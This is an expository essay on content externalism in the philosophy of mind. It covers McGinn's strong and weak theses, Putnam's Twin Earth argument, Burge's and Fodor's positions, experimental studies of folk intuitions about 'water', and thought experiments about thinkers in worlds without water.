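# Weak externalism about mental content and the conditions for ascribing beliefs

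## Mental content, belief ascription, and the two strengths of externalism

Externalism about mental content is the view that what a person believes, wants or fears depends partly on the world outside that person's body. Internalists hold instead that a person's inner state settles what that person thinks. The modern debate goes back to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1975 that the meaning of a word like "water" depends on what the substance around its speakers actually is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge noticed soon afterwards that the point also applies to the contents of beliefs, since people report beliefs in those same words.

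In *Mental Content* (1989), McGinn distinguished strong from weak externalism. The strong form holds that thinking about a kind of thing requires interacting with it, while the weak form requires only that it exist somewhere in the thinker's world. This difference determines how many of a person's thoughts externalism can apply to, and what an externalist can say about thinkers who have never encountered the things they think about.

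Externalism about mental content is distinct from the similarly named thesis of the extended mind, which holds that the physical machinery of thinking can include notebooks and other things outside the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* treats the two as logically independent, and philosophers commonly accept one and reject the other.

### Reading a belief ascription

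Suppose Ruth lifts the kettle and switches it on without filling it. Her brother says, "Ruth believes that there is water in the kettle." His remark is a belief ascription, a statement that a subject believes something. The that-clause, "that there is water in the kettle", gives the content of the belief, which is what Ruth takes to be so. If the kettle is empty, her belief is false, but its content is the same.

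The content of a mental state is distinct from the attitude a person takes toward it. Ruth could hope, doubt or fear that there is water in the kettle, and the that-clause would not change. Philosophers in this debate usually leave out knowledge. Nobody can know that it is raining unless it is raining, so knowledge depends on the world trivially, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* excludes it for that reason. Beliefs can be false, so they don't depend on the world in this way, and if they depend on it at all, the reason must lie in their content.

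An ascriber can also choose whether to describe the object of a belief in their own terms or the believer's. Say the kettle once belonged to Ruth's grandmother, but Ruth doesn't know this. Her brother can truly say that Ruth believes *of* their grandmother's kettle that it has water in it. But he would be wrong to say that Ruth believes *that their grandmother's kettle has water in it*, if he means to convey how she thinks of it. The "of" version is a *de re* ascription (Latin for "of the thing"), which describes the object in the speaker's terms. The "that" version, read as capturing how Ruth thinks, is *de dicto* ("of what is said").

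Externalism follows almost trivially for *de re* ascriptions, because believing something of an object seems to require that the object exist, as the older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The serious dispute is about *de dicto* ascriptions. Ball (2007), in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, therefore stipulates a *de dicto* reading when setting out the standard externalist thought experiment. Otherwise, an internalist could grant that two people face different objects and still insist that their thoughts have the same content.

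Ruth's brother assumes both that she has beliefs and that her belief is about water rather than, say, any clear liquid that will boil. Evidence for one assumption may not be evidence for the other. Nobody doubts that Ruth has beliefs, but it takes an argument to show that they are about water in particular. An observer may have a fair guess at what a dog would believe if it had beliefs, but still doubt that it has any.

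Thought experiments in this field tend to address only what a subject believes. In *Externalism, Naturalism and Method*, Ludwig (1993) illustrates this with a creature that natural selection has adapted to its environment and that is a perfect physical duplicate of a thinking being. Ludwig finds no contradiction in supposing that this creature has no mental states. Many physicalists would reject that possibility because they think the physical facts determine the mental facts. But even if they are right, asking what a duplicate believes assumes that it believes something.

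The two questions are connected in one way. Every belief has a content, so if every content a subject might have comes with a condition the subject fails to meet, the subject has no beliefs. A theory of content can therefore have consequences for who counts as a believer, sometimes ones its author did not expect.

### Wide and narrow content

An exact copy of Ruth in different surroundings, alike in every particle of her body and in every sensation, would be her intrinsic duplicate. Internalists hold that such duplicates must share all their mental contents. On this view, content *supervenes* on a thinker's intrinsic properties, which means that two thinkers cannot differ in content without differing intrinsically. Externalists hold that some contents can differ between duplicates. Content that can differ in this way is *wide* (or "broad"), and content that cannot is *narrow*. Carruthers,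 in *Content for psychology*, draws the same distinction in terms of how content is classified. Wide content is classified by its relations to objects and properties in the world, and narrow content is classified without regard to them.

One can be an externalist about some contents and an internalist about others. Perhaps Ruth's belief about the kettle is wide while her thought that two and two make four is narrow. Externalism is a claim about at least some contents, and whether it holds for all of them is a separate question.

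The meaning of "inside" is not obvious here. If it means the physical state of the body, then Descartes, the standard example of an internalist, does not count as one, because he believed in a non-physical soul. The newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits this difficulty to Katalin Farkas. McGinn has come to a similar view. In *Externalism Re-Formulated*, he observes that a thinker whose brain was in the chest would pose no threat to internalism, although that thinker's meanings would not be in the head. He proposes dropping talk of heads, space and causes, and defining externalism as the claim that how a mental state seems to its subject does not wholly fix its content. For most purposes the choice of definition makes no difference, because the duplicates in the usual examples are alike both physically and in how things seem to them.

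### Sunburn

Donald Davidson's 1987 comparison with sunburn is the standard way to explain how a state of Ruth's can owe its identity to something outside her. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. As Borgoni and Souza (2009) put it in *Davidson's Externalisms*, two burns might look exactly the same and yet only one of them be sunburn, because a different source of heat produced the other. The sunburn is still located on the skin, even though it counts as sunburn only because of the sun.

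Davidson was criticizing Putnam's slogan that meanings are not in the head. Putnam had shown, at most, that the external world helps to *identify* a meaning or belief, which does not imply that the meaning or belief is located there. Philosophers now say that the belief is individuation-dependent on something external, meaning that it would not be that belief, or a belief of that kind, without the external thing. The newer encyclopedia entry adds the example of a planet, which would be another kind of celestial body if it had no star to orbit.

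Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, argues that sunburn is a bad comparison for belief. A knife and a broken bottle may leave indistinguishable scars, but neither scar is *about* anything, whereas a belief is about something by its very nature. This objection has some force against Davidson's larger aim of showing that each belief can be identical with an event in the brain even though its content depends on the world. It does not affect the more modest point that a thing can be in one place and be classified by its relation to something elsewhere. One clear case is enough to show that this is coherent, and sunburn is such a case whatever one thinks about minds.

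The sunburn example is also limited in another way. The sun has to act on the skin, so the example illustrates strong dependence. A pebble that is smaller than Jupiter better illustrates weak dependence. The pebble has that property only if Jupiter exists, but Jupiter need never have affected the pebble.

### Differing duplicates and accounts that mention the world

Externalists have made two claims that are easily confused. The first is that duplicate thinkers can differ in mental content. Farkas (2003), in *What Is Externalism?*, calls the version based on such pairs "Twin Earth externalism", after Putnam's imaginary planet where a different liquid fills the lakes. The second claim is that a correct account of what it is to have a certain content must mention the thinker's surroundings. Burge's later definition makes this second claim without mentioning duplicates. It holds that many mental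 states are "constitutively what they are partly by virtue of relations" to a wider reality (quoted in Sawyer 2018, *Subjective Externalism*).

Martin Davies called the claim about duplicates *modal* externalism and the claim about the correct account *constitutive* externalism, and suggested that the constitutive claim might be true where the modal one is false. He described two ways this could happen. There might be a necessary link between a thinker's inner constitution and the relevant feature of the environment, so that no internal duplicate could exist in an environment that differed in that feature. Or the account of the content might mention the environment only in general terms, as "whatever feature is related in such-and-such a way to this inner state", so that moving the thinker to another environment need not change the content.

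Ludwig rejects the distinction between the two strengths of externalism. On Ludwig's definition, an internal property is one that a thing could have even if no other concrete thing existed. A property with a necessary link to the environment is therefore not internal, and two thinkers who share it have more in common than their internal properties. This also applies to states that fit Davies's general formula, if being in them requires some external object or other. Ludwig concludes that the only way to establish externalism is to show that internal duplicates can differ in mental content.

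Ludwig's argument works given the definition, but it obscures the fact that duplicates can differ in two ways. They may believe different things, as in Putnam's story, or one may have a content that the other lacks because nothing in its world supplies it. On Davies's general formula, a duplicate of Ruth alone in an otherwise empty universe would lack the content even if changing from one non-empty environment to another made no difference. So an externalist who cannot find a Putnam-style pair for some content can still defend externalism about that content, and McGinn's weak externalism relies on this second kind of difference.

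### The strong and the weak thesis

Let S be a thinker, C a content and X some item outside the mind, such as the substance water. McGinn's two theses are then:

- **Strong externalism about C:** S has C only if X exists in S's environment and S interacts with it.
- **Weak externalism about C:** S has C only if X exists in S's world.

"World" here means everything that exists, including remote galaxies. This wording follows two reports of the book. Macdonald (1998), in *Externalism and Norms*, explains the distinction by whether X must be in the thinker's environment or merely in the thinker's world. Ian Hacking, who reviewed *Mental Content* for the London Review of Books in 1989, explains that the strong thesis requires some interaction between the person and the item, while the weak thesis requires only that the item exist. Hacking also reports McGinn's own gloss, on which strongly external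 content depends on the person's passage through the world, and weakly external content on the kind of world the person passes through. Hacking thought this gloss a strange blend of metaphor and logic. An item can be in a person's environment without her interacting with it, as when a mineral lies undiscovered under Ruth's house all her life. The strong thesis depends mainly on interaction.

X also needs some limits. McGinn wrote in 1989 of a connection with "conditions in the nonmental world", a phrase that Lumen Learning's *Concepts and Content* reproduces, so Ruth's own ideas do not qualify. X should not be a number or another abstract object either. If numbers exist at all, they presumably exist in every possible world, so requiring them to exist would rule nothing out. Ludwig leaves abstract objects out of the definition of externalism for this reason. McGinn's later reformulation, however,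 allows numbers and other people's mental states to help fix a thinker's content.

Strong externalism about a content entails weak externalism about it, because anything in S's environment is also in S's world. The reverse does not hold. Suppose the only water in Ruth's world is in a galaxy too far away for anything there to have ever affected her. She then meets the condition in the weak thesis but not the one in the strong thesis, so the two theses differ on her case, though whether she could think about water is open to argument.

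It is natural to hear the weak thesis as an extra demand, as though a thinker had first to meet some water and then also to live in a world that contains it. That gets the logic backwards. Anyone who has met water lives in a world with water, so for a content that is strongly external the weak thesis has nothing to add. Its value lies in the contents for which the strong thesis is *false*. A philosopher who concludes that people can think of some X without ever having met it need not become an internalist about that thought, because the existence of X may still be necessary. The possibilities for a given C and X are these:

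| | S has interacted with X | X exists, but S has never interacted with it | X does not exist in S's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak theses both true | C possible | C impossible | C impossible |
| Only the weak thesis true | C possible | C possible | C impossible |
| Neither thesis true | C possible | C possible | C possible |

The middle row shows where weak externalism is useful. It also explains a remark of McGinn's that can seem contradictory. In a footnote that Macdonald reproduces, McGinn says that one can be a weak externalist about a kind of content and still "deny vehemently" that anyone can give a Twin Earth case for it. Putnam put his second planet in our own universe, so both planets belong to the same possible world. If X exists in that world, the weak condition holds for the inhabitants of both planets and can't distinguish them. It could only distinguish Ruth from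 a duplicate in another possible world with no X. Weak externalism about a kind of content is therefore not refuted by the failure of a Twin Earth case for that content.

Commentators disagree about what McGinn concluded. Macdonald reports that McGinn rejects strong externalism and accepts only the weak form, whereas Ball treats McGinn as a leading defender of strong externalism. The footnote supports Ball's reading on natural kinds. McGinn writes there that reflections on Twin Earth "imply strong externalism, not just weak", and claims the merely weak position for "certain kinds of content". Hacking also describes McGinn as fully accepting the argument about water and then asking how far it extends. McGinn was probably a strong externalist about natural kind concepts that are not built from other concepts, such as *water*, and a weak externalist about some other contents. These positions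 are consistent because each thesis applies to one content at a time.

### What a necessary condition leaves open

Both theses state conditions that are necessary for having a content but not sufficient. A pebble lying in water on Earth inhabits a world with water, yet it has no thoughts about water. For the same reason, Ruth's brother cannot work out from either thesis alone which that-clause to use. Something further must determine that her belief is about water rather than liquid, wetness or the kettle's weight. McGinn looked for this in biology, in the purposes for which kinds of thought evolved. Hacking names Ruth Millikan as the main inspiration for that approach.

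Ball cautions that a Twin Earth story, if it succeeds, shows only that one particular thinker in one particular setting lacks a concept. It does not show that nobody could have the concept without interacting with the relevant stuff. To establish this general "only if" claim, one has to survey many cases and find no exception, and a single well-made exception would refute it. Content externalism in the broad sense, the claim that some duplicates differ in mental content, can therefore be true even if every proposed condition of the strong type is false.

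The weak thesis is harder to refute, but it can become empty. Externalists often reserve the label "natural kind concept" for concepts that pick out a real kind, so *unicorn* and *phlogiston* do not count. Ball remarks that this usage makes it trivially true that nobody has a natural kind concept unless the kind exists. If weak externalism meant only that, it would just be a claim about how a label is used. To be worth defending, the thesis has to mean that a thinker in a world without X would not have the same thought as a thinker in a world with X, however similar the two were internally and whatever philosophers called the concept involved.

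It is also unclear what sort of necessity "only if" expresses. Michael McKinsey argued in 1991 that externalism clashes with the ordinary assumption that people know their own thoughts without investigating the world. Ruth can tell by reflection that she is thinking about water. If she could also tell by reflection that such thoughts require contact with water, she could deduce by reflection alone that she has been in contact with water, which is absurd. Adopting the weak thesis instead does not help much, since she could then deduce in the same way that water exists.

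Ball avoids the problem by denying that there is any such condition on having the concept. Other externalists, as Macdonald reports, keep the condition but deny that anyone can know by reflection alone which concepts are subject to it. They treat the condition as a fact about what the thought is, and discovering it may require chemistry as well as philosophy. The two theses are most defensible on this second reading, as claims about what having a content requires rather than about what a thinker can work out from the meanings of words.

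### Other things called "weak externalism"

"Weak externalism" does not always have McGinn's meaning. Cynthia Macdonald used the phrase in the title of *Weak Externalism and Mind-Body Identity* (1990), which addresses a different problem, how externalism relates to the identity of mind and body. In her 1998 paper, she sets McGinn's version aside as unlike most others and warns that externalist theses can be strong or weak in several ways. She also distinguishes externalism about *types* from externalism about *tokens*, a contrast that bears on mind-body identity and is easy to confuse with McGinn's. The first concerns kinds of mental state, such as thinking that salt dissolves in water, while the second concerns whether a particular mental event could have occurred without the external thing. Macdonald defends externalism about types and internalism about tokens, but neither view settles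 whether a thinker must have encountered salt to have such a thought.

*How Narrow is Narrow Content?* (1994) uses "weak" in another sense, for a version of what Recanati calls radical externalism, the view that no content is independent of the outside world. The weak version still divides content into a narrow and a wide part, as long as the narrow part is not considered purely internal, while the strong version rejects the division. Recanati's distinction is therefore about how much of an older theory an externalist can keep, rather than McGinn's question of how close the external item must be to the thinker.

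## Water on Twin Earth: thoughts that vary with local surroundings

In 1975 Hilary Putnam described two people who are exactly alike inside and yet, he argued, mean different things by the same word. One lives on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, a planet elsewhere in our universe that matches Earth in almost every respect. Each person on Earth has a double there who speaks what sounds like the same language. But the liquid in Twin Earth's lakes and rivers is XYZ, Putnam's abbreviation for a compound quite different from H2O. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst just as well. People on Twin Earth call it "water", but philosophers call it "twater" to avoid confusion.

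In 1750, nobody on either planet knows the chemistry of the local liquid. Oscar lives on Earth, and Twin Oscar is his double. If the two men swapped places overnight, neither would notice. Farkas points out that the argument against internalism depends on this. If twater, the liquid on Twin Earth, were blue and bitter, an internalist could easily agree that the men mean different things by "water", since the two liquids would seem different to them. An internalist could also agree if Oscar had learned that water is H2O and Twin Oscar that it is XYZ.

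Oscar says, "Water is wet," and Twin Oscar makes the same sounds. Both speak truly, but Oscar's remark is true because H2O is wet, and Twin Oscar's because XYZ is. On Putnam's view, if a traveler brought Oscar a bottle of XYZ and Oscar called it "water", Oscar would be wrong, even though no chemist of his day could have corrected him. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head does not determine what such a word refers to.

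A well-known flaw in the story is that human bodies contain a great deal of water, so a man full of XYZ is not an exact copy of Oscar. Dierig (2025) notes in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited* that another example, from Burge, avoids this problem. Burge's Twin Earth has a metal that resembles aluminum and serves many of the same purposes but differs chemically. Most philosophers have kept the water example anyway, on the understanding that they could switch to the metal if challenged.

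### From what Oscar means to what he believes

Putnam's conclusion was about words. McGinn in 1977, and Burge in papers of 1979 and 1982, extended it to beliefs. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. Oscar and Twin Oscar are intrinsic duplicates.
2. Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and not to XYZ, while Twin Oscar's word "water" applies to XYZ and not to H2O.
3. So when each man says "There is water nearby", the two sentences have different truth conditions, and therefore different meanings.
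4. *The step from language to mind:* the sentence in a that-clause gives the content of the belief, and a speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence has a belief whose content is what that sentence means.
5. So Oscar and Twin Oscar have beliefs with different contents.
6. So the inner state of a thinker does not fix all of that thinker's mental content.

Line 3 assumes that meaning includes truth conditions, which most parties accept. The disputed premises are 2 and 4. Putnam did not need premise 4, and at one point he said the twins had the same beliefs and thoughts. As Farkas observes, he could do this because he was arguing only about language. Anyone who wants to show that the twins' beliefs differ cannot start by stipulating that they are the same.

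### Is the liquid on Twin Earth water?

Burge declined to argue for the view that XYZ is not water, which he called "pretty obvious, pretty widely shared". An opponent can reply that "water" means a clear, drinkable liquid that boils at 100 °C. In that case XYZ is water, both men's words cover both liquids, and premise 2 is false. Putnam's verdict also seems to need some form of essentialism, the view that a hidden makeup determines what a substance is. *Externalism without Essentialism* raises this objection against Putnam, who later distanced himself from essentialism but kept the verdict.

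Several groups of researchers have tested Twin Earth cases on people who are not philosophers. Koch and Wiegmann (2022), in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, ran two online experiments, each with 200 native English speakers. Participants first had to pass a short training exercise on the difference between a statement being true and a speaker having good reason to believe it, and about a quarter failed. The rest read about a group from Earth who arrive on Twin Earth in 1750. One of them, Mary, points to a pond and says there is water in it. Only about 15 percent judged her statement true, and a parallel story about salt gave nearly the same result. The other 85 percent or so based their judgment on a chemical fact that nobody in the story knew.

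But when asked what Mary's word *refers* to, about half of the same participants chose either XYZ or both liquids. Koch and Wiegmann reasonably suspect that these participants were thinking of what Mary meant to talk about, because the training had covered truth but not reference. Their explanation also suggests that the 85 percent figure is partly due to the training. Earlier studies without training found both similar and much lower figures.

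Answers also change when people don't have to choose between yes and no. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe recruited 600 people online and analyzed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read one story, about water, gold or tigers. Of those who read about a Twin Earth liquid just like water on the surface, 25 percent said simply that it is not water and 21 percent said simply that it is. The other 54 percent chose the statement that there is a sense in which the liquid is water, but also a sense in which it is not truly water at all. When the liquid didn't look like water, 81 percent said it was not water.

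Undecided people might choose a long option that partly agrees with every side, so Tobia and colleagues had a second group rate the two halves of the statement separately. Those who read about perfect lookalikes agreed mildly with each half, averaging 4.7 and 4.4 on a seven-point scale. Tobia and colleagues take this as evidence that people apply two standards to natural kinds, one based on appearance and use and the other on deeper structure. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports a direct test of that idea, with 600 participants and three types of question. The results did not support the prediction that "water" has two extensions, and they fitted the older view that underlying structure alone determines what the word applies to.

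Judgments vary between groups as well. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, found that Italian chemists give chemical composition more weight than Italian laypeople do when deciding what counts as water. They also describe a ten-country study by Edouard Machery and colleagues that included a story about a liquid resembling water but with a different chemical structure. Indonesian and Indian participants relied less on chemical structure than Americans did, and more educated participants relied on it more.

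These findings weaken Burge's claim that the verdict is too obvious to need an argument, but they do less damage to premise 2 itself. If "water" has one sense tied to chemistry and another tied to appearance, the twins still differ in what they mean when they use it in the chemical sense, and externalism needs only some contents to vary. Premise 2 would fail for a community whose word really did mean "clear, drinkable liquid", but it could still hold for speakers elsewhere. Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, likewise question what kind of variation in usage would count against externalism. The experiments were about words and samples, and did not address what Mary believes, which depends on premise 4.

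### The that-clause

An internalist might grant that the twins' words differ but say that their beliefs differ only *de re*, in that Oscar believes *of* H2O that it is nearby and Twin Oscar believes this *of* XYZ. But if "water" in "Oscar believes that there is water nearby" only picked out a liquid, we could replace it with "H2O" and the report would stay true. Oscar in 1750 has no beliefs about hydrogen, so the word also seems to capture how he thinks of the liquid. Dierig gives a reply of this kind on Burge's behalf.

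Burge's own arguments for the step are weaker. He argued that Twin Oscar could not have acquired the concept of water, because he has never had contact with water and speaks a language with no word for it. Dierig answers that this presupposes a theory of how people acquire concepts, which Burge did not defend. Burge also argued that if Twin Oscar had beliefs about water, many of them would be false, since there is none around him, and yet he gets on exactly as well as Oscar does. But acting successfully doesn't always require true beliefs. If the liquid near Oscar were XYZ, his belief that there was water nearby would be false, but he could still drink it.

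Instead of these arguments, Dierig uses Saul Kripke's principle that if a normal speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence that translates as "p", then that speaker believes that p. Twin Oscar assents to "There is water nearby". We may report him as believing that there is water nearby only if the identically worded English sentence correctly translates his. His sentence is true, but the English sentence is false of his surroundings, which contain no H2O. Since a correct translation never turns a truth into a falsehood, we have to translate his sentence as "There is twater nearby" and report a belief about twater.

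Dierig acknowledges that the argument identifies the belief Twin Oscar expresses but leaves open whether he also has a belief about water that he has no words for. To save internalism, one would have to ascribe both beliefs to both men. The only apparent ground for doing so is the principle that if two concepts come with the same mental images and methods of recognition, anyone who believes something using one concept also believes it using the other. Putnam's example of elms and beeches is a counterexample. Many people can't tell the two apart and would describe each as some leafy tree. On this principle, if they believe there is an elm in the garden, they must also believe there is a beech there. Nobody would accept that, so there is no good reason to accept the same inference about water. The that-clause step therefore holds, but only because we have no reason to ascribe the extra belief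 to Twin Oscar, and the argument doesn't prove that he couldn't have it.

### Why contact makes the difference

Putnam's two planets are in the same universe, so that universe contains both H2O and XYZ. Each twin therefore meets the weak condition for thinking about either substance. The twins are also internally alike, so neither the weak condition nor their internal states explain why one thinks about H2O and the other about XYZ.

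The twins do differ in which liquid each has drunk, washed in and talked about with his neighbors. If their thoughts differ, local contact has to be the reason, which is why McGinn held that Twin Earth supports strong externalism about water. The weak condition would have explained the difference just as well if Putnam had put Twin Earth in another possible world, with no H2O there and no XYZ here.

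The contact need not be direct. People who have never knowingly seen an elm can still think about elms, because their use of the word connects them to the trees through other speakers. (Burge's patient with mistaken ideas about arthritis depends on other speakers in a further way.) The Twin Earth case shows only that contact is decisive for two men who have no other way of thinking about either liquid. It leaves open whether somebody could think about water without such contact.

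It is also unclear which contact counts when a person has had both kinds. On Kripke's account, a word keeps its original reference as long as later speakers don't intend to change it. Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt held that a word refers to the main causal source of the information speakers associate with it, so its reference can change without anyone noticing. Koch and Wiegmann designed their experiments to test these accounts against each other. In one version of the story, Mary's group lives on Twin Earth for 40 years, drinking XYZ and calling it "water". In the other, everyone falls asleep on arrival and wakes 40 years later, having had almost no contact with XYZ. Mary then repeats her remark about the pond. In the first version, 40 percent of participants judged it true, compared with 11 percent in the second. For salt, the figures were 53 and 16 percent.

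This favors Evans and Devitt, though most participants still thought Mary was wrong about the water. Evans had predicted a long confused period in which a word is tied to both its old source and its new one. If Mary's beliefs change along with what her words refer to, as premise 4 implies, then her thoughts gradually come to be about a different liquid while everything seems the same to her.

### What the twins have in common

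Internalists can concede all this about ordinary belief reports and still insist that the twins share something important. Both men reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and both expect to get wet when they swim. Jerry Fodor proposed in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that they share a narrow content, which he understood as a function from a thinker's surroundings to a wide content. If we call this function *n*, then *n*(Earth) is the content that there is water nearby, and *n*(Twin Earth) is the content that there is twater nearby. Both men have *n*, but their wide contents differ because they live on different planets.

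It is hard to say in words what *n* is. Any that-clause we use contains words with wide meanings, so it gives one of the function's values rather than the function itself. Some philosophers also doubt that *n* should be called "content", because it is not true or false by itself. Fodor accepted that nobody could express *n* directly, but he and Burge disagreed about whether psychology needed it, as Fodor thought it did. By then Fodor agreed that the contents of ordinary beliefs are wide. As Macdonald explains, he objected only to the further claim that a scientific psychology should classify mental states by those contents.

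Fodor argued that sciences classify things by their causal powers, meaning what they can bring about, and that the twins' beliefs have the same causal powers. Oscar's belief leads him to fetch water and Twin Oscar's leads him to fetch twater, but Fodor held that a fair comparison has to keep the setting fixed. If both men are on Earth, both fetch H2O. Without some such rule, he argued, the most trivial relation would count as a causal power. Suppose we call every particle in the universe an H-particle whenever a certain coin lies heads up, and a T-particle whenever it lies tails up. Turning the coin over reclassifies every particle but doesn't change what any of them can do.

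Burge's best reply was that sciences often classify things by their relations to a normal setting. An organ is a heart because of its role in circulating blood. Burge imagined a physically identical organ that pumps waste in a different kind of body. A surgeon might be able to swap the two, but a physiologist would still treat them as different kinds of organ because they have different functions in the bodies they belong to. Fodor's test leaves out those functions by moving everything into one setting. Macdonald agrees with Burge, and also draws on the similarity between psychological explanation and functional explanation in biology.

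In 1991, Fodor refined his position to allow that some relational properties are causal powers, such as being a planet, which affects how a body moves. But he required that the link between such a property and its effects be something we could discover to be false. Thoughts about water lead to actions directed at water rather than twater, but this link doesn't meet his requirement, because it follows from how we describe the thoughts and the actions. Fodor is more convincing about what explains an arm movement, which is the same on both planets, while Burge is more convincing about what explains how people manage to deal with the particular things around them. Even if Fodor is completely right, line 5 of the argument is unaffected, because it concerns beliefs as people ordinarily report them.

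### Where the inside ends

The argument also relies on a line between what is inside a thinker and what is outside. Farkas argues that most philosophers have drawn it in the wrong place, at the skin or the skull. Suppose that in 1750 Oscar has meningitis, and Twin Oscar has a disease with the same symptoms caused by a different bacterium. Each says, "Meningitis is a dangerous disease." If the twins have different thoughts about water, then by the same reasoning they have different thoughts here, even though the bacteria are inside their heads.

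One could object that these two men are not physical duplicates, so their case is irrelevant to externalism. Farkas replies with a joke in which someone stipulates that the twins must also wear identical neckties, then announces that mental content does not supervene on bodies plus neckties. The claim would be true, but the neckties add nothing to the argument, and Farkas thinks exact physical likeness adds nothing either. The argument depends instead on the twins' situations being subjectively indistinguishable, meaning that everything would seem the same to the two men if they changed places. This definition also correctly makes Descartes an internalist.

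If Oscar could never notice the difference between his situation and his twin's, someone else may be better placed than he is to know what he is thinking. Farkas accepts this unwelcome consequence and takes it to explain why self-knowledge has seemed a problem for externalists in particular. If the boundary between internal and external were the skin, internalists would have the same problem, since people can't discover the state of their brains by reflection any more than the chemistry of a lake.

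Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, doubts that any line will do. The test is whether a proposed definition of "intrinsic to the thinker" puts well-known philosophers on the side where everyone already places them, without adding commitments that they would reject. The main candidates fare as follows:

| A feature is intrinsic to the thinker if... | The problem, according to Gertler |
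|---|---|
| it is a physical feature inside the skin | Descartes comes out as an externalist, because he denied that physical features fix thoughts |
| it is inside the skin, or depends on nothing outside the skin | the bacteria count as internal, so the meningitis case poses no threat to internalism although it parallels Putnam's |
| it affects how things seem to the thinker, in a way that gives the thinker special access to it | externalism conflicts with self-knowledge by definition, although most externalists think the two are compatible |
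| the thinker could have it even if no other concrete thing existed | the views fall on the right sides, but "other" just means "outside the thinker", which is the phrase that needed explaining |

The last row is close to Ludwig's definition of an internal property. Gertler also considers asking what is intrinsic to thoughts rather than to thinkers, but this changes the question unless a thinker is just a bundle of thoughts. Gertler concludes that "externalism" does not name a single thesis and that philosophers should stop arguing about it under that name.

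This is a serious objection to some of the more ambitious claims on both sides, but it does little to weaken the argument about Oscar. In the version with the metal, the twins are alike both physically and in how things seem to them, so premise 1 holds wherever one draws the line. McGinn's two theses also don't mention the skin. The meningitis case does require some care with the word "environment" in the strong thesis. Gertler imagines that each bacterium first appeared in the sufferer's own body and has not yet spread beyond it. If Oscar can think about meningitis in that situation because of his contact with the bacterium, then his environment, in the sense relevant to the strong thesis, includes the inside of his own head.

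## Thinking about water where there is none

Oscar and Twin Oscar have each spent a lifetime in contact with some liquid. To see whether that contact is necessary, we have to take the liquid away and ask what a person could still think about it. Removing water from the planet is enough to test the strong thesis, but to test the weak one we have to remove it from the whole universe.

### Four set-ups

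On Earth, Oscar drinks H2O, washes in it and talks about it, but knows no chemistry.

The dry planet has no water, although H2O exists in galaxies that have never affected it. A double of Oscar lives there. He seems to see rivers and to fill his glass at the tap, but he and all his neighbors are under a lasting illusion.

In Vera's universe there is no water anywhere. Vera is a chemist who works with hydrogen and oxygen. She has calculated that two atoms of hydrogen could bond with one of oxygen, and that the compound would be a liquid that wets whatever it touches. (Such a universe needs luck, because the two gases combine at a spark.)

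The barren universe has neither water nor a theory of it. Another double of Oscar lives there, under the same illusion as the double on the dry planet.

Can these people believe that water is wet?

| | Strong externalism about water | Weak externalism about water | Internalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth: Oscar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dry planet, water elsewhere: Oscar's double | No | Not ruled out | Yes |
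| No water, but a theory of H2O: Vera | No | No | Yes, if someone on Earth with her inner states could |
| Neither water nor theory: Oscar's double | No | No | Yes |

All three views agree that Oscar, on Earth, can have the belief about water. He has interacted with water, so water exists in his world, and nobody doubts that he meets the other conditions for the belief. The strong thesis excludes everyone else because none of them has interacted with water. It excludes Vera despite her calculations, since it makes no exception for people who know a lot.

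According to the weak thesis, no one in the two universes without water can have the belief. The thesis leaves open whether the double on the dry planet has it. He meets the condition, but something else would have to make his thought be about H2O rather than XYZ, and it is hard to think what that could be.

On the internalist view, only a person's inner state determines what they believe, so both doubles believe whatever Oscar believes. Vera's inner state differs from Oscar's, so comparing them doesn't show whether she can believe that water is wet. But a chemist on Earth could have learned about water only from a textbook, and her inner state might match Vera's exactly. If that chemist could believe that water is wet, then on the internalist view so could Vera.

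Oscar's two doubles are alike inside, and the same things have affected them. They differ only in whether there is water in places neither will ever hear from. Weak externalism adds something to strong externalism about water only if such a difference can affect what somebody thinks.

### Burge on having the concept without the stuff

In *Other Bodies*, Burge (1982) approached such cases by asking what would make a person's concept that of water rather than twater. Suppose a man as ignorant of chemistry as Oscar is alone in a world without water, and has never encountered it or met anyone who has. Nothing about him gives us a reason to call his beliefs false when evaluated in a world whose lakes hold twater and true when evaluated in one whose lakes hold H2O. Burge concludes that this man lacks the concept of water.

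He would probably have the concept of water if he had interacted with water and held a few simple true beliefs about it, even without other speakers. He would also have it if he belonged to a community that knew enough chemistry, even without water. If the whole community had hallucinated its lakes and rivers, it could still distinguish water from twater by chemical analysis, provided that its other beliefs were not all illusions too. Burge adds in a footnote that a sufficiently precise thinker could introduce a concept of a natural kind without any causal contact with samples of it. Scientists seem to do this when they describe a substance before anyone has found it.

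In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev described an unknown element resembling aluminum, which chemists found four years later and named gallium. Successful predictions like this count against the strong thesis but not against the weak one, because gallium already existed. Vera's case is a better test of the weak thesis, since the substance she describes exists nowhere.

Suppose Vera has a double on the dry planet, whose universe contains H2O in remote galaxies. Both women have done the same calculations about the same gases. If the double can believe that water is wet, it is because of her theory, which Vera shares. It is hard to see what water that has never affected either of them could add. So anyone who grants the concept to the double has good reason to grant it to Vera, in which case the weak thesis about water is false.

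A defender of the thesis could say that Vera has the concept *H2O*, built from the concepts of hydrogen and oxygen, but not the concept *water*. The two concepts apply to the same stuff, but Oscar has only one of them. The theses would then cover only atomic concepts, those not built from others. This restriction is reasonable, but it protects the strong thesis as much as the weak one. So if Vera has the concept *water*, the weak thesis seems to be false for that concept, and if she doesn't, it seems to be true only because the strong thesis is true.

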